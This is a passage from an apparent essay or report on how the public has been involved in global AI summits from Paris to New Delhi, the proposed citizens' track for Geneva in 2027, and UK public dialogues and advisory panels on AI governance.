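This would keep the first track small enough to reach agreement, but it would also put most newcomers in the track with less power. One of the memo's main co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would benefit from a place in the first track. Contributors did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

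The 2023 panel took no seats at Bletchley Park and did not slow the negotiations, so the reasons for keeping a summit small do not count against a deliberative review. A host could keep its guest list at 50 and still pay for a dozen citizens to study the agenda beforehand.

### Paris

The Paris summit of February 2025 gave the public a formal role, though only in the preparations. In an online consultation on how AI should serve the public good, anyone could post short proposals and vote for or against them, or choose a neutral option. According to *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), the consultation's report, 11,661 people took part over seven weeks and cast more than 121,000 votes.

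The organisers grouped 502 valid proposals into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones. Like the People's Panel, most voters supported public education about AI, stronger laws and some form of global governance. Voters were divided over requiring companies to retrain staff, an idea close to the panel's proposal for a training fund. But the organisers had combined that idea with claims that AI was a positive solution and that some jobs would inevitably disappear, and people may have disliked those claims rather than the retraining requirement.

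The consultation reached about a thousand times as many people as the panel, but it had the same weaknesses as Polis, the online voting system that Lord Holmes had recommended. This kind of consultation works best for finding out which ideas deserve a longer discussion. The exercise also consulted more than 200 experts. In The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, the organisers called it the first such extensive engagement before a global AI summit.

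The organisers promised to give the results to the summit's working groups, but it is unclear what the groups did with them. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) mentions more than 800 people from companies, research and non-governmental organisations who met regularly in the months before the summit, but it does not mention the public consultation.

According to the same programme, the public could attend a weekend of events on AI and culture. Civil society organisations had places at a forum on 10 February, alongside companies, governments and researchers. Heads of state and government held a plenary session the next day. The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists governments, international organisations, civil society, companies and academics as participants.

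Civil society had a larger role than in Seoul, but some groups still found it inadequate. Days before the summit, more than 40 experts supported a call from the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) for more meaningful inclusion. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) later judged in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the working groups' impact had varied and that access to the main summit had been restricted.

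### New Delhi

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was open to the general public, and the organisers recorded 600,000 participants, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. This was an enormous change from Bletchley Park, though attending a summit does not by itself give people a say in its decisions.

India had also set up working groups and included civil society sessions in the main programme. Hickok and colleagues, who helped organise one of the side events, welcomed the greater role for people from Asia, Africa and Latin America. But they found little connection between these discussions and what governments decided. The organisers did not let civil society in on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and company executives attended.

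Tennison was even more critical. In the Deccan Herald article *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, she complained that organisers had brought in students to increase the numbers and had added women to panels at the last minute. She said the most important day left no time for dialogue or dissent. Tennison campaigns for public involvement, so she was likely to notice its absence, but Hickok and colleagues gave a similar account of that day.

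In the same article, Tennison still called Bletchley Park exclusive, but she now thought it had come closer than any of its successors to winning concrete government commitments and bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. A few critics in a small meeting may have had more influence than thousands at a very large one.

Connected by Data also helped run the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium in both cities. The New Delhi edition presented more than 90 studies and projects on public participation in AI. It let researchers and campaigners compare methods, but it did not bring in randomly chosen citizens to judge the summit.

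### A citizens' track for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Davies and others are campaigning for a "citizens' track" there and at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Community discussions and citizens' assemblies around the world would send their conclusions to these meetings, which would set aside time to consider them. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies calls the places where this would happen "docking points".

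The campaign has made some progress with officials. In March 2026, a section of the Swiss foreign ministry helped host its first workshop, which more than 50 people attended. The campaigners launched a white paper at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 6 July. They also published a collection of more than 80 examples of public participation in AI.

But helping to host a workshop does not commit the Swiss government to anything, and the next stage of the campaign had no dedicated budget at the end of July. Davies hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would contribute to the UN's next dialogue, in May 2027.

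Participants at that first workshop worried that public engagement would reach only people who already had the interest, time and money to take part, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Some also thought the word "citizen" could exclude immigrants and refugees. The 2023 panel's lottery had avoided part of the first problem, but a network of self-organised assemblies would lack that protection.

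The panel was an early experiment that contributed to the idea for the campaign. Davies names it as one of several projects the campaign draws on, and the campaign's design also owes a good deal to a similar effort at the UN climate talks.

### Public dialogues in the UK

Several British projects have since resembled the panel, though they may not have copied it. The public dialogues that the University of Cambridge commissioned in 2024 are the most closely connected to it. Hopkins Van Mil ran them, and the Kavli Centre, one of the panel's funders, was again a partner.

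*AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) describes two one-day workshops held that September, with 21 people in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge. Participants received £180 each and discussed health, education, policing and energy with AI specialists. Recruiters had asked people how hopeful they were about AI as well as how much they knew about it, so that the groups would include a range of opinions. The 2023 lottery had balanced knowledge of AI but not attitudes towards it.

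Participants wanted people to make the important decisions, with AI as a "co-pilot", and wanted anyone who disliked AI to be able to use public services without it. They also proposed independent regulators for each sector that would include members of the public. This proposal is more specific than the panel's call to put citizens at the heart of decisions, because it would give them seats on a body with a defined job.

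The workshops also showed that the choice of subject affects what people say. Many participants began by worrying about job losses, but the discussion moved away from this when the organisers asked about overworked nurses and teachers. It might have stayed on job losses if they had asked about call centres instead.

Harris and colleagues explain why they held the dialogues by referring to the new Labour government's plans for AI and to earlier public dialogues in general, but they do not credit the panel. Hopkins had wanted to use "lightning deliberation" in other work, and these short workshops may be an example, but the evidence for a direct link is that some of the same organisations were involved in both.

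There is less sign of a connection with the People's AI Stewardship Summits, which the Royal Academy of Engineering held in Belfast, Glasgow, Liverpool and Swansea, ending in London in July 2025. Local people met entrepreneurs, academics and policymakers. In London, they discussed health and transport, then considered what government, industry, academia and civil society should each do. Some wanted independent regulators "with teeth". Most answered "not yet" when a surgeon asked whether they would let a machine operate on them by itself.

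The People's Panel had considered the same four sectors, but many public dialogues divide the subject this way, and the Academy's account of the London event does not mention the panel. The Academy also had its own purpose for the summits, which its director of enterprise valued as a chance for company founders to meet the people who would use their technology. Such meetings can improve a product without giving the public any say over whether to adopt it.

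The proposal closest to the panel's idea of a continuing national conversation came from a one-day meeting in Edinburgh in spring 2026. The 99 participants, drawn from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, recommended that the UK government establish a standing citizens' assembly on AI, with randomly selected members and proper funding. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in support, but does not cite the People's Panel.

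Most people at the meeting were stakeholders, and its designer, Oliver Escobar, is a professor of public policy and democratic innovation. The meeting therefore shows that people who work with AI and public policy may also want a citizens' assembly, but not how widely the public shares that wish. A standing assembly could replace its members regularly, whereas the panel had asked to keep its existing ones.

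### Government policy in 2026

The government has brought some of its former critics into its advisory bodies. Tennison now chairs the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which advises ministers and senior officials in DSIT and first met on 2 March 2026. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists 14 other members, including Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC and Neil Lawrence, who signed the 2023 letter. Others come from Lloyds Banking Group, Mumsnet and Girlguiding.

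Unions now have a place in these discussions, which they did not have at Bletchley Park. But the members are experts and representatives of organisations, not people chosen by lottery. This is much closer to the expert roundtables the panel proposed than to its idea of citizens sharing in decisions.

Connected by Data also says that its comments on a draft of the government's Data and AI Ethics Framework led to an emphasis on participation by the public, civil society and workers. Its call for AI education for all citizens had less success. More than 70 people and organisations signed its open letter on the subject, and a minister replied, but the government then launched an AI Skills Hub in early 2026 without involving community groups. A second letter, with over 100 signatories, had not been answered when Connected by Data published its annual report.

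The strongest sign of official interest in deliberation concerns digital identity rather than AI. Connected by Data helped the team planning public consultation on digital ID, and a People's Panel on the subject was due to meet between May and July 2026, with Tennison on its oversight board. Greater Manchester had used almost the same name in 2022, so the name is not evidence that this panel followed from the 2023 one. But Tennison had direct experience of the AI panel and, as a board member, could advise on how to run this one.
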